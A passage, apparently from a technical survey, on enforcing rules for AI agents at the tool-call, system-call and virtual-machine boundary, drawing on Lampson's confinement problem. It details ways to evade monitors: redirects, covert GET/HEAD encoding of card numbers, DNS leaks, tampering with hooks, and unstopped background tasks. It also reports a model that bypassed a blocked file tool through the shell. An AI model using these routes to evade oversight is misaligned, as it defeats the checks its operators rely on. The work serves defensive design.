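In the web-testing example from the previous section, the client has authorised GET and HEAD requests to subdomains of example.com. (GET fetches a page, and HEAD fetches only information about it.) The agent sends a GET request to `api.example.com/admin`, which the monitor allows. The server responds with a redirect, which tells the agent to look for the page at `admin.example-corp.com` instead. The agent then sends a request to that address, but the monitor refuses it because the host is not a subdomain of example.com.

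Now suppose the check covers only tool calls. The agent calls a tool that fetches a web address, and the check allows the call because the host is authorised. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so the tool contacts the second host before it returns. The log has one line, which names the first host. If the harness also enforces the client's limit of 10,000 requests by counting calls, and every fetch leads to one redirect, the agent can make 20,000 requests before the harness stops it.

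Inspecting the call more carefully would not have prevented this, because the server chooses the second address only when it replies. The developer could make the tool return the redirect to the model, which would then have to issue a second call, but every tool that uses the web would need the same change. David and colleagues instead treat each request as a separate event, so their monitor can allow the first and refuse the second.

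Ordinary web pages raise the same issue even without a redirect, because they often load scripts, style sheets and images from other companies' servers. David and colleagues suggest that the contract list these hosts in advance and apply stricter rules to them, such as forbidding requests that carry credentials.

One tool call can have a very large number of effects. In *AgentBouncer*'s tests, runs without an attack averaged 28,167 decisions about system calls and network requests. The agent was limited to 40 rounds of querying the model and running its tools, so each round averaged at least 700 decisions. Most were for routine operations, such as reading a shared library to start a program.

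A declaration therefore has to specify a level of detail as well as a list of classes. David and colleagues count a web request as one event and treat earlier steps, such as looking up the host's address, as preparation. This keeps contracts short, but a lookup also sends a message to a name server. If the lookup happens before the check, an agent could put a customer's name in the host name, and the domain's owner could receive it even though the monitor then refuses the request. An office that wants to rule this out has to declare lookups as a separate class.

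### Meaning against coverage

A check at the tool call uses the tool's name and typed arguments, such as `pay_invoice`, the invoice number and 600 euros. It can also use the conversation that led to the call. The same `send_email` call may be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent read earlier, so a rule about the call alone would be too strict or too lax. FORGE records which messages and results each call depends on, and its rules can follow these links backwards. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted content influenced the email and the email depends on a sensitive file.

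Such a check has no information about what a program does after it starts. In one of AgentBouncer's test attacks, an attacker supplies a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks that a proposed code change is well formed but also deletes a system file that holds user-group passwords. The call and its output look normal. Two defences that examined only prompts and tool calls let the deletion happen. A third avoided it only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the tool.

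The kernel receives the deletion as a system call that names the file, whichever program makes the call. But encryption hides the content of web requests from the kernel, so installing a software package and uploading stolen data both appear as a connection to a numerical address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and recovers their method, full address and content. For other connections, AgentBouncer gets only the host and port.

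File writes have the same limitation. AgentBouncer checks the path of a write but not its content, and 5 of 20 attacks succeeded in adding malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. The path alone doesn't show whether such a write is proper. An agent asked to change the shell's settings has to write to this file, but one asked to edit a README has no reason to. When no stored decision covers a request, AgentBouncer passes the task and the tool call to a language model to judge. This takes some account of why the agent is making the call, but nobody can prove a theorem about the model's judgement, and the paper claims no formal guarantee.

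| Place of the check | Information in an event | Rules it can express | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | tool, typed arguments, earlier calls and results | "no `pay_invoice` call without approval", "no email to outsiders after reading a customer file" | what a program does once it runs |
| Decrypting web proxy | host, method, full address, content | "only GET requests to example.com", or a payment limit if the proxy can interpret the bank's requests | local files and programs, traffic it can't decrypt |
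| System call | file path, program, network address and port | "no writes outside the project folder", "no connections except to these addresses" | web method, amount, purpose |

If a level can't express a rule, the office has to substitute a stricter or a looser one. At the system-call level, the stricter version of R2 forbids all connections to the bank, so no invoices get paid. The looser version allows the connections and sets no limit.

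Some designs combine two levels. *AgentSight* (2025) reads agents' encrypted traffic alongside their system calls, so an observer can compare the model's tool calls with what happened, but it doesn't block anything. *AgentKernel* (2026) first evaluates the tool call and uses it to derive a list of permitted system calls. The kernel then enforces that list on the tool and every process the tool starts. This would stop `validate_patch` from deleting the password file, if the list leaves that file out. *AgentKernel* doesn't enforce R2, because the list for `pay_invoice` must include a connection to the bank, and a payment of any size can go through that connection. Enforcing R2 requires a check that has access to the amount at the point where the money moves.

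### Reads, replies and temporary files

Reading a local file changes nothing outside the agent and discloses nothing by itself, so it doesn't meet the definition of an effect. Anderson's monitor still checks reads, and the FS class includes them. Reads matter for rules like R3, where a monitor may need to know which files the agent has read to decide whether an email may go out. For this, the monitor only has to observe the reads, as with the failed logins in Basin and colleagues' example. In one AgentBouncer test, an attack tried to read a configuration file and post its contents to a stranger's server. AgentBouncer allowed the read in three of the four versions of the attack and blocked the posting in all of them. A rule against the access itself, such as "the agent must not read salary files", does require the monitor to mediate reads.

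Some reads also disclose information. A GET request fetches a page, but it also sends the server the address the agent requested. In David and colleagues' example, a planted instruction makes the agent request an evil.com address that contains the stolen findings.

Reading a local file can also disclose it, because the harness sends the contents to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, reading a customer file sends it to an outside address, which breaks R3 as written. *Kairos* treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider doesn't collude with an attacker. AgentBouncer also trusts the provider. Under these assumptions, R3 becomes "no customer file goes to an outside address other than the model provider's". The difference may matter to an office that has promised its customers confidentiality.

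Guarantees also commonly exclude the agent's written reply. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. 14.1% of the attacks succeeded against a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE's rules about the origin of each action cut this to 0.2%, not counting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked. The remaining successes concerned the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check in that deployment. *Kairos* also excludes harm an agent causes through its reply alone.

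A guarantee that excludes replies does not cover deception of the person who reads them. Suppose the agent writes that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the office manager pays the new account by hand. The money goes to a thief, but the monitor had no payment to check because the manager made the transfer. The guarantee covers what the agent does through its tools and programs, so the office still has to verify what the agent tells people.

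*Kairos* leaves temporary files unmediated because changes confined to them stay inside the agent. This exclusion does not weaken the guarantee as long as no outsider can read the files and no other program uses them later. AgentBouncer's limitations include code that an agent writes during its run and an automated build job executes afterwards. If a nightly job in the office runs scripts from a shared temporary folder, the agent can leave a payment script there and end its session with no payment in the log. The office should therefore delete the agent's temporary files when the session ends, or count as an effect every file that outlives the session or that another program can read.

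### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The customer wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to the program's owner. If the service computes a wrong result, the customer has the result as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others use parts of the system that few people would list as means of communication:

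- The service creates a temporary file to which its owner has access, and the owner collects the data before the service finishes and the file disappears.
- The service encodes data in the bill for its work, which the owner has to receive.
- The operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service opens and closes such a file, and the owner learns one bit each time by trying to open it. Two more files keep the sender and the receiver in step.
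- The service varies how heavily it uses the disk and the processor, and a program running at the same time measures how much the system slows down.

The file-lock example shows that even a read can disclose information, because it changes what other programs can do. Lampson calls the last kind a *covert channel*, one that nobody intended for transferring information. Such a channel is noisy and may be slow, but with a suitable code it can transmit data reliably as long as the service has any measurable effect on performance.

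Lampson says it would be enough to forbid the confined program from calling any other program. But this would also forbid calls to the operating system, so hardly any useful program could run. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. Lampson thinks the number of channels is surprisingly large but finite, and doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

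An event alphabet lists the effects that the guarantee covers. David and colleagues exclude both the content of permitted messages and their timing. Each event has a timestamp, but the contract language has no condition that uses it, so an agent can encode data in the delays between permitted requests. A longer alphabet could cover either case, but it would still omit other things that an outsider can measure, such as the load on the machine.

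Even with a complete alphabet, where the monitor records everything, the agent can send information to an outsider by choosing among the traces that the rules permit. If the outsider can distinguish $N$ of these traces, the agent can send up to $\log_2 N$ bits. In the web-testing contract, the agent may use either GET or HEAD for each request, so someone who controls the target server can read GET as 1 and HEAD as 0. A 16-digit card number takes 54 such requests, well within the 10,000 that the contract permits. The agent has broken no rule about individual requests, and the soundness theorem still holds.

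Lampson's remedy, which he calls masking, is to let the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from published prices, as in a purchase order, and the service can decline the job. The office could do something similar with payments. An agent that writes the reference line on a transfer can put a customer's address there. The monitor could instead fill in the line from the approved invoice and send all payments at a fixed hour, so that the agent can't use the text or the timing to leak information. For covert channels, masking may mean slowing a program down or generating needless disk activity, and Lampson warns that this may be very inefficient.

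An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The contract's budget already does this for the choice between GET and HEAD, which can carry at most 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) over the whole engagement. That is enough for more than a hundred card numbers, so a limit that makes stealing a customer database impractical may not protect a single password.

The office can therefore defend R3 as a rule about identifiable transfers of files, but not as a promise that outsiders learn nothing about its customers. Where leaking even a few bytes would matter, the office can take the precaution of Lampson's cautious customer and give the agent only the data it needs, since an agent can't encode card numbers it never receives.

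## Checking at the tool call

Most agents check an action just before the harness carries out a tool call. *Cordon* lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK among the systems that do this. It attributes the choice to ease of integration, because a tool call is where the model's text becomes an action. This check gives complete mediation of payments or messages for some agents, but not for an agent with a shell.

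### One call, step by step

The check usually runs in a hook or a proxy. A *hook* is a program that the harness runs before it executes a call. A *proxy* is a separate program between the harness and the tools. Proxies often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. The proxy offers the agent the same tools as the real server, so neither the model nor the tools need to change.

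Suppose the office uses a hook, and the agent has already paid the first two invoices.

1. The model outputs a `pay_invoice` call for the third invoice, with the amount of 600 euros.
2. The harness reads the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to the hook.
3. The hook finds the manager's approval, as R1 requires, and adds 600 to the 740 euros already paid.
4. The new total of 1,340 euros is within R2's limit, so the hook allows the call. The harness pays through the bank, logs the call and returns the result to the model.
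5. The model now asks to pay an approved invoice of 900 euros, which would bring the total to 2,240. The hook denies the call and gives the reason. The harness does not contact the bank, and the model receives the reason instead of a result.

Claude Code's hooks follow this pattern. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a developer can restrict a hook to certain tool names and arguments, and Claude Code runs the developer's script only if both match. If the script returns nothing, the ordinary permission rules still apply to the call. But in the software kit for GitHub's Copilot agent, a hook that returns nothing allows the call. So if a developer forgets to handle a case such as a payment, Claude Code could ask for permission first, while the Copilot agent could make the payment.

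Products also differ in what they do when the check fails. A Claude Code hook can get its decision from a tool on an MCP server, but if that server isn't connected, Claude Code records an error and proceeds with the call. The model-based reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer. Li and colleagues gave each of them five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action in all five cases after one to three minutes of retries. Complete mediation requires blocking the action when the check fails, because otherwise a network fault can let a payment through unchecked.

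A proxy can also hide tools from the agent. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of a proxy that filters the list of tools when the agent asks for it. With access rules only in the prompt, the rate of unauthorised calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. Adding a list of permitted tools to the prompt lowered it to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and the proxy's filtering lowered it to zero.

### When the tool set is closed

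A check at the tool call covers every effect in a class under three conditions:

- The agent acts only through a fixed set of tools, and every call to them passes the check.
- Each tool causes only the effects that its declaration lists.
- No tool runs general programs.

These are enough because the agent can act only through tool calls, so any effect in the class must come from one. The check examines that call before it runs, and the tool's declaration identifies the effect as possible. The check can therefore stop it.

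The third condition follows from the second. A tool that runs arbitrary programs can cause any effect its account permits, so an accurate declaration would have to list every one of those effects. A check that refused any call that might make an unapproved payment would then refuse every shell command, including the one that renames scanned receipts.

The office can meet the conditions for payments by removing `run_command`. Of the four remaining tools, only `pay_invoice` can reach the bank, so the hook mediates every payment the agent can make. For R3, the owner has to go through the tools again, looking for ways to send a customer file outside. `send_email` can obviously do this, but `pay_invoice` can also carry text in the reference line of a transfer. `read_file` is harmless if it opens only local files, but if its developer also lets it accept web addresses, reading one sends a request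 to an outside server.

Tools that don't look like a shell can also allow general programming. A spreadsheet tool may run macros, and some database tools accept commands that start other programs. The owner therefore has to examine what each tool's inputs can make it do rather than rely on its name.

### The query system of 1972

Anderson made the same distinction between two uses of one computer. The Honeywell 6000 series operating system had major flaws that let users who could program bypass its security controls. Anderson still thought such a machine could run a secure query system, whose users look up records in a database. The system's designers would have to build in a check on every reference to the database. They would also have to ensure that "the users have only the facilities of the query system at their disposal" and could not use those facilities for general programming.

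The panel said much the same about transaction-processing systems and about AUTODIN, a military message-switching network. Existing equipment could support several levels of secrecy in such systems if nobody used it for anything else. The panel found no system that it could certify if users could write programs on it.

The difference comes from what interprets the user's request. In a query system, software reads and carries out each request, so a check in that software applies to every request. Anderson thought a programmed interpreter might serve as the reference monitor there, but that a system for general use would need hardware to do the checking. A harness with a closed tool set is such an interpreter, because the model's output has no effect until the harness reads it. But when `run_command` starts a script, the processor executes the script's instructions directly, without the harness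 reading them.

Anderson recognized that someone could plant a "trap door", a hidden way to suspend the checks, in the query system or in the software beneath it, so everyone who designed or maintained either would need a clearance. In the office, the corresponding risk lies in the code of the harness and its four tools, and in whoever can issue updates to them.

### ARM and Agenra

Two systems from 2026 show what this architecture can do, but both depend on conditions their own code can't establish. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a proxy for MCP. ARM checks each call against four layers of rules, and any layer can block it. The first layer sets fixed limits, such as a ban on arguments that contain credentials. The second checks where the call's inputs came from, the third derives limits from the tool's declared arguments, and the fourth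 applies the operator's rules.

For the second layer, ARM keeps a graph that links each call to the data it used and produced. Every piece of data has a trust level, and the trust of a call $c$ is the lowest level among the data it depends on, however indirectly:

$$\mathrm{MinTrust}(c)=\min_{d\,\in\,\mathrm{Ancestors}(c)}\mathrm{trust}(d).$$

In one of Chinaei's tests, a contact record had a trusted name and an untrusted email address, which an attacker had supplied. A simpler monitor let the agent write to that address because the address had appeared in an earlier result. ARM traced the address to its own field in the record and blocked the message.

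Complete mediation in ARM depends on its proxy being the only path between the agent and its tools. Chinaei calls this "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". The threat model also specifies a single agent that acts on the outside world only through tool calls. ARM can refuse a call to run code, but if it allows one, the program may open its own network connection and bypass ARM.

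Proxies can also miss calls to built-in tools. A University of Vermont guide notes that Claude Code's file tools run inside the Claude Code process. Calls to them never go to an MCP server, so an MCP proxy can't intercept them.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a policy language whose monitor runs functions with machine-checked proofs. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. The agent refers to documents and addresses by handles, which are labels for values that the monitor has stored. When it asks to send something, the monitor retrieves the actual values and checks four things:

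- The classification of everything in the message is public.
- The tool that removes private fields produced the body.
- The recipient is the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
- Both the user's and the application's permissions have a send left.

The monitor deducts the send before the mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. In the office, if a tool repeated a payment because the bank's reply got lost, this rule would require a separate permission for the second attempt.

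The proofs hold only if whoever installs Agenra meets several conditions. One is that "Tools must perform only declared effects", and another is that every relevant send or write passes through a point that the policy models. Shivakumar and colleagues list complete mediation among the remaining premises. To show what happens when a declaration is wrong, they register a batch tool with fewer effects than it performs. The monitor then admits an undeclared deletion, although each step of its check is correct.

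Agenra also assumes that the monitor handles calls one at a time, and it uses a lock to ensure this. Suppose the office has paid 1,340 euros and the model issues two payments of 500 at once. If the hook adds each payment to the old total, it gets 1,840 both times and allows both, and the total reaches 2,340. A hook that enforces a budget has to finish counting one payment before it checks the next.

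An office with a closed tool set can check these conditions by reading the list of tools and their code. But Shivakumar and colleagues warn that their barrier between agent and monitor does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If a tool ran the agent's Python code in the same process as the monitor, that code could reach the monitor's records.

### An agent with a shell

Coding agents need to run programs, so they can't have a closed tool set. The Vermont guide describes two ways Claude Code can reach a user's files: through its built-in file tools, and through the shell and every process the shell starts. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

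One response is to inspect the shell command before it runs. *CARE* (2026) checks the command's syntax, its meaning and the paths it mentions, and passes some cases to a language model. This can catch a command whose text shows the harm. It can't establish what a script will do if the command only names the script, and David and colleagues' undecidability result rules out a general method for determining this. Anthropic describes Claude Code's filter for matching hooks to shell commands as best-effort. When the filter can't determine which commands an input will run, it runs the hook anyway. Anthropic still recommends the permission system for any strict prohibition.

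Li and colleagues tested how well checks on individual tools work in practice. They used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, all connected to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Every run used a fresh container with no internet access and no person at the keyboard. The study covered the default, edits and bypass permission modes. In Claude Code, bypass mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments such as containers.

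In the study's scripted runs, a script issues the tool calls instead of a model, which shows what the harness would allow any model to do. In the real-model runs, a model decides which calls to make, and Li and colleagues repeated each of these runs five times. They judged the outcome by inspecting the container, because a tool's output can be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

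The task in the file experiment was to write a harmless file outside the agent's workspace, the folder it is supposed to stay in. In scripted runs in bypass mode, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write. The shell wrote to the same place under all three programs. In all five Gemini CLI runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

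The task in the network experiment was to fetch a page from an internal host. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have their own tools for fetching pages, which check the host. Codex CLI has no such tool. In scripted runs, the shell reached the host under all three.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool outside the workspace (scripted, bypass mode) | writes | writes | refuses |
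| Shell outside the workspace (scripted, bypass mode) | writes | writes | writes |
| Built-in fetch tool, internal host (scripted) | checks the host | no such tool | checks the host |
| Shell, internal host (scripted) | reaches it | reaches it | reaches it |
| Internal host reached (real model) | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Claude Code's zero says nothing about its harness, because the model never tried to reach the host. The scripted run shows that the shell would have got there. Since the model was the same in all three programs, Li and colleagues suspect the system prompts and the choice of tools, though they did not separate these causes. An evaluator who only watched the real-model runs could have concluded that Claude Code blocks internal hosts, and a new system prompt might have overturned that conclusion the next day. (Five runs per program are in any case too few to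 estimate a rate.)

In Gemini CLI's case, the user had asked for the file, so the model wasn't disobeying its user. When one tool failed, the model used another that worked. A model that just keeps trying to finish its task can bypass a check on a single tool this way, even with no attacker involved. Anyone who reads only the file tool's log entries would also be misled, because those entries show a refused write outside the workspace and no successful one, even though the file is on the disk.

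Bypass mode is meant to have few checks, and this is a fair defense of Claude Code and Codex CLI, because Claude Code's approval prompt and Codex CLI's sandbox held in the other two modes. But a person approving a shell command has to predict what a program will do from its text. A sandbox limits the process and everything it starts, so it isn't a check at the tool call. Anthropic also offers a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands, but leaves it off by default.

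Li and colleagues' audit gives hooks full marks for being impossible to bypass, which seems to contradict the experiments. They resolve this by adding that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. The mark is right for calls, because the model can't run a hooked tool without triggering the hook, but it would be wrong for effects such as file writes, which a second tool can also cause. *Metis* (2026), which proposes another gate for tool calls, concludes that a gate must report which effect paths it mediates.

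Hooks can also be open to tampering. Claude Code reads its hooks from settings files. Li and colleagues found that all three agents could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in edits mode. They did not test whether the programs adopt the changes. Claude Code lets administrators define hooks in centrally managed settings, and a user's own settings can't disable those hooks.

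### Sub-agents, plugins and background tasks

Many harnesses let an agent start *sub-agents*, additional copies that work on part of the task. In Li and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs across the three programs and three modes. Claude Code's hooks also run for a sub-agent's tool calls and receive its identifier.

Rules that limit a running total need more care. If the office's hook kept a separate total for each sub-agent, it could let two of them spend 2,000 euros each, even though their combined spending exceeded the limit. If a shell script starts a second agent program on its own, the first harness doesn't handle that agent's calls. Chinaei leaves multi-agent systems to future work.

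Plugins can make a rule stop applying without any error. When a plugin brings its own MCP server, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the names of the server's tools, so a hook that the office wrote for the payment server's original tool names doesn't run for the renamed tools. The office could therefore lose its R2 check by installing the same payment tools as a plugin. Some plugins also supply functions that run inside Claude Code's own process. Because that process is supposed to enforce the rules, these functions are part of the trusted computing base.

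The same thing happens when a developer adds a tool and forgets to connect it to the check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which studies how agent frameworks stop actions, calls complete mediation "an assumption, not a guarantee", because one unconnected tool bypasses its check. The paper also restricts each tool's network access, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of sending data unnoticed.

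Background tasks can outlast the call that started them. In Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Code's stop function reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. A Claude Code log could therefore record that a payment script had stopped when it was still making payments. Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly in the same runs, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping a task.

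Claude Code's Monitor tool can also start shell commands. Hooks for the shell tool cover these commands only from version 2.1.314, which is later than the version Li and colleagues tested. In earlier versions, a rule about shell commands applied to the shell tool but missed commands started by Monitor.

### The case for checking here

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to check at the tool call. Rules can use the same terms as the person who sets them. One line of the Agenra policy for Alice's report requires the email's body to come from the tool that removes private fields, and another permits one send to the address from the directory. An office manager could read both and notice a mistake.

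Readable rules can still have surprising consequences. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to a supplier called Baker, and a second allows a single payment to Archer. For each payment, the monitor uses the first unused permission that fits. The owner then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays Archer first, it uses up the widened permission, and the payment to Baker fails. The agent can also now pay Archer twice, using one permission for each payment.

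Shivakumar and colleagues use an example of this form, with deletions instead of payments, to show that a wider permission can block legitimate work and allow forbidden work at the same time. They built a checker for such changes, and in tests it approved all 21 revisions that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

Refusals at this level also help the agent. When told that an invoice would exceed the limit, it can request a higher limit from the manager or pay a smaller invoice first. GitHub also advises developers to give a reason for each denial so that users understand it.

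Explanations can leak information, though. In Chinaei's main example, an attacker's planted instruction makes the agent try to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses, but the agent can tell from the wording of the refusal that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker in a message that contains no protected data. ARM treats the next tool call after any denial as possibly influenced by it and refuses that call. This will block some innocent calls, and it can miss a leak that the agent delays by several steps. The office can reduce the problem by giving reasons that depend only on information the agent already has, such as the sum of its own payments.

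Checks with fixed rules are fast. All of ARM's layers combined took less than a millisecond per call in Chinaei's three test scenarios, compared with 100 milliseconds or more for one query to a language model. In Agenra's tests, median times for whole tasks of three to five calls ranged from 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds, including the time to run the tools. Reviewers that are language models need far more computation. Li and colleagues measured between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens per reviewed action for Claude Code's reviewer, and about 6,000 for Codex CLI's.

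The strongest reason to check at the tool call is that with a closed tool set the check can be complete, even if an attacker controls the model. In one of Shivakumar and colleagues' trials, planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen-based agent send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. The agent never sent it when guarded by Agenra or by a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand. However, it finished its task in only 5 of the 20 attacked runs, with or without a guard.

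Many agents that answer customers or process invoices don't need a shell. If some of the work does need one, the office can split the work between two agents, one with the payment tool but no way to run programs, and one that can run scripts but has no access to the bank. If both run on one machine, they need separate user accounts. Under all three programs that Li and colleagues tested, a process could read secrets such as access keys from the environment of another process belonging to the same user. A script from the second agent could take the first agent's bank key that way and pay without calling `pay_invoice`.

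## Checking at the boundary of the agent's machine

A coding agent has to run programs, so a check on its tool calls can't cover everything it does. The alternative is to enclose the agent and check whatever crosses the boundary. In the office, the script in line 8 can compute anything inside the agent's machine, but it has to send a request to the bank to pay an invoice. A `pay_invoice` call or a shell command has to do the same, so a monitor at the edge of the machine can check the payment without working out which program made it.

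Two systems from late 2026 place this boundary differently. AgentBouncer puts the check between the kernel and the programs that the agent's tools run. Kairos runs the whole agent, including its harness, in a virtual machine and checks what goes in and out.

### AgentBouncer: a check on system calls

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network without a system call. In *AgentBouncer*'s tests, the agent's tools ran in a container, while the harness and AgentBouncer ran outside it. When a program in the container makes a supervised system call, the kernel passes the call to AgentBouncer before executing it. AgentBouncer turns the call into an *access request*, which specifies the operation, the resource it targets and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. Web requests arrive through the proxy in the same form, with the method as the operation and the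 address as the resource.

AgentBouncer then takes up to four steps and stops at the first one that produces a decision:

1. It looks for an earlier decision by its language model on the same request in the same run.
2. It consults a fixed profile of 60 rules, which allow routine operations such as running system programs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that includes this resource.
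4. It asks the model, which the paper calls the arbiter.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the access request. It doesn't receive tool outputs, where an attacker may have planted instructions. It judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It denies an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and allows a clearly safe one even if the need for it is unclear. In other cases, the less necessary a request is, the stronger the evidence of its safety must be. A denied call fails with a permission error, so the program that made it can often carry on.

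Reusing approvals is less dangerous in AgentBouncer than in the `npm test` case, where a trusted command could later run different code. If an attacker rewrites a script after the arbiter has approved running it, AgentBouncer lets the new version start but still checks the system calls it would need to do any harm. Approving whole folders is riskier. In one test, the arbiter let a harmless command read a file under `/sys` and extended the approval to everything in that folder. An attack could then read a kernel setting there without going through the arbiter.

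The test set had 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: an instruction planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and malicious code in the project. Each attack took place while the agent was working on a real programming task. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%, or 36 attacks. Most of these were steps that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing with it. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. The average run took 108 seconds with AgentBouncer, up from 60.

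The same tests show why the check has to come before the effect. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, uses a language model to review system events after they have happened and kills the process responsible if the model flags them. 33.82% of the attacks succeeded against it. In 24 attacks the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in 37 others it stopped the attack only after part of the effect had occurred. *Agent-Warden* records events without trying to stop them. It does so from inside the kernel, which it assumes to be sound, and treats the agent's harness as untrusted.

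Of the 28,167 decisions in an average run without an attack, only 7.8 reached the arbiter. Judging every request would have taken the arbiter about 25 hours per run. The agent still needed the arbiter to be usable. When the researchers removed it and denied everything outside the fixed profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks, and it solved those only because it could submit a patch without writing to the project's files.

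A fixed rule in AgentBouncer denies every direct network connection except those to its own proxy and to addresses within the machine. If the kernel is sound and the check covers every connection, an owner reading AgentBouncer's records can conclude that all traffic from the tools to the outside went through the proxy. Some of the requests the proxy forwarded may still have been improper, because the arbiter made some of those decisions.

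The exception for local addresses can also let actions bypass the check. Suppose an office runs AgentBouncer directly on its own machine, where a banking program started before the agent did. A script could make a payment by sending that program a request over a local connection, unless the check also covers the banking program.

The claim also depends on binding, which means that the kernel must execute the same call that the monitor judged. Binding isn't automatic. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the kernel's general mechanism for passing system calls to another process is not intended for implementing security policy.

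Finally, AgentBouncer trusts the harness, which runs outside the container. Some harnesses, such as Claude Code, run their file tools inside their own process, so those tools would need a separate check.

### Kairos: the whole agent in a virtual machine

*Kairos* encloses the harness as well. It runs an unmodified agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The monitor sits on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine, and needs no cooperation from the agent, so it also works with closed-source products. Three channels lead out of the machine:

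- The *file* channel gives access to the user's working folder. A process on the host carries out every operation, and changes go to a separate layer until the monitor applies them to the real folder.
- The *network* channel leads to a proxy that decrypts web requests. A firewall redirects all outgoing traffic to it.
- The *control* channel is the agent's terminal, through which the user sends the task and receives the answer.

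Anything that crosses one of these channels is an event

$$e=(ch,\ dir,\ op,\ obj,\ v),$$

where $ch$ is the channel, $dir$ the direction (in or out), $op$ the operation, $obj$ the outside source or target, and $v$ the content. If the script pays the fourth invoice, the event is an outgoing POST request on the network channel, addressed to the bank, with an order for 5,000 euros as its content. A `pay_invoice` call that sent the same request would produce the same event. The log of the afternoon would therefore no longer look the same with and without the hidden payment.

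The trace $\sigma=e_1e_2\cdots e_n$ lists the events in the order in which they reached the monitor. For each outgoing effect $e_i$, the monitor makes a decision based on the whole trace so far:

$$\delta(\sigma_{i-1},e_i)\in\{\text{release},\ \text{refuse},\ \text{defer}\}.$$

To defer an effect is to hold it back until a later decision. The effects that outsiders can observe form a second list, $\mathrm{obs}(\sigma)$, in the order in which the monitor released them. Kairos makes three guarantees, which it calls *confinement*:

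1. Every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These follow from the way effects enter $\mathrm{obs}(\sigma)$. If the three channels are the only ways out, an effect can enter the list only when the monitor releases it, which happens only after a decision. The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds for both hostile and clumsy agents. It also holds if the monitor makes bad decisions.

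The first guarantee provides the coverage premise for everything that crosses the boundary, and the third provides the part of binding that concerns refusals. For rules about order, such as R1, an auditor should read $\mathrm{obs}(\sigma)$ rather than $\sigma$, because a held effect happens later than when the agent proposed it.

In the paper's measurements, this mediation added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

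### Confinement is guaranteed, authorization is measured

Confinement ensures that the monitor can stop the fourth payment, but not that it will. *Kairos* uses the term *authorization* for the choice of which effects to release, and makes no guarantee about that choice.

The owner writes a policy that names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the parties who may receive that data. If a rule forbids an effect, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that control the effect, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. If both hold, it releases the effect. If not, it defers to an *oracle*, which is a language model by default but can be a person. In the office, the monitor could release a payment directly if the account number came from the owner's instructions, but would defer to the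 oracle if the number came from a supplier's email. The oracle can release a deferred effect but can't override a refusal.

The monitor has no access to the agent's reasoning, so it traces values by comparing text. It treats a recipient as trusted if the same string, ignoring capitalization and spaces, arrived earlier from a trusted source. It searches outgoing requests for sensitive data in a similar way. An agent can defeat this search by encoding a customer's address before sending it. Kairos therefore assumes, for authorization only, that the agent may obey planted instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise data. If the agent does disguise data, the owner can still claim that every request that left the machine passed through the monitor, but can't claim that the requests contained no customer data.

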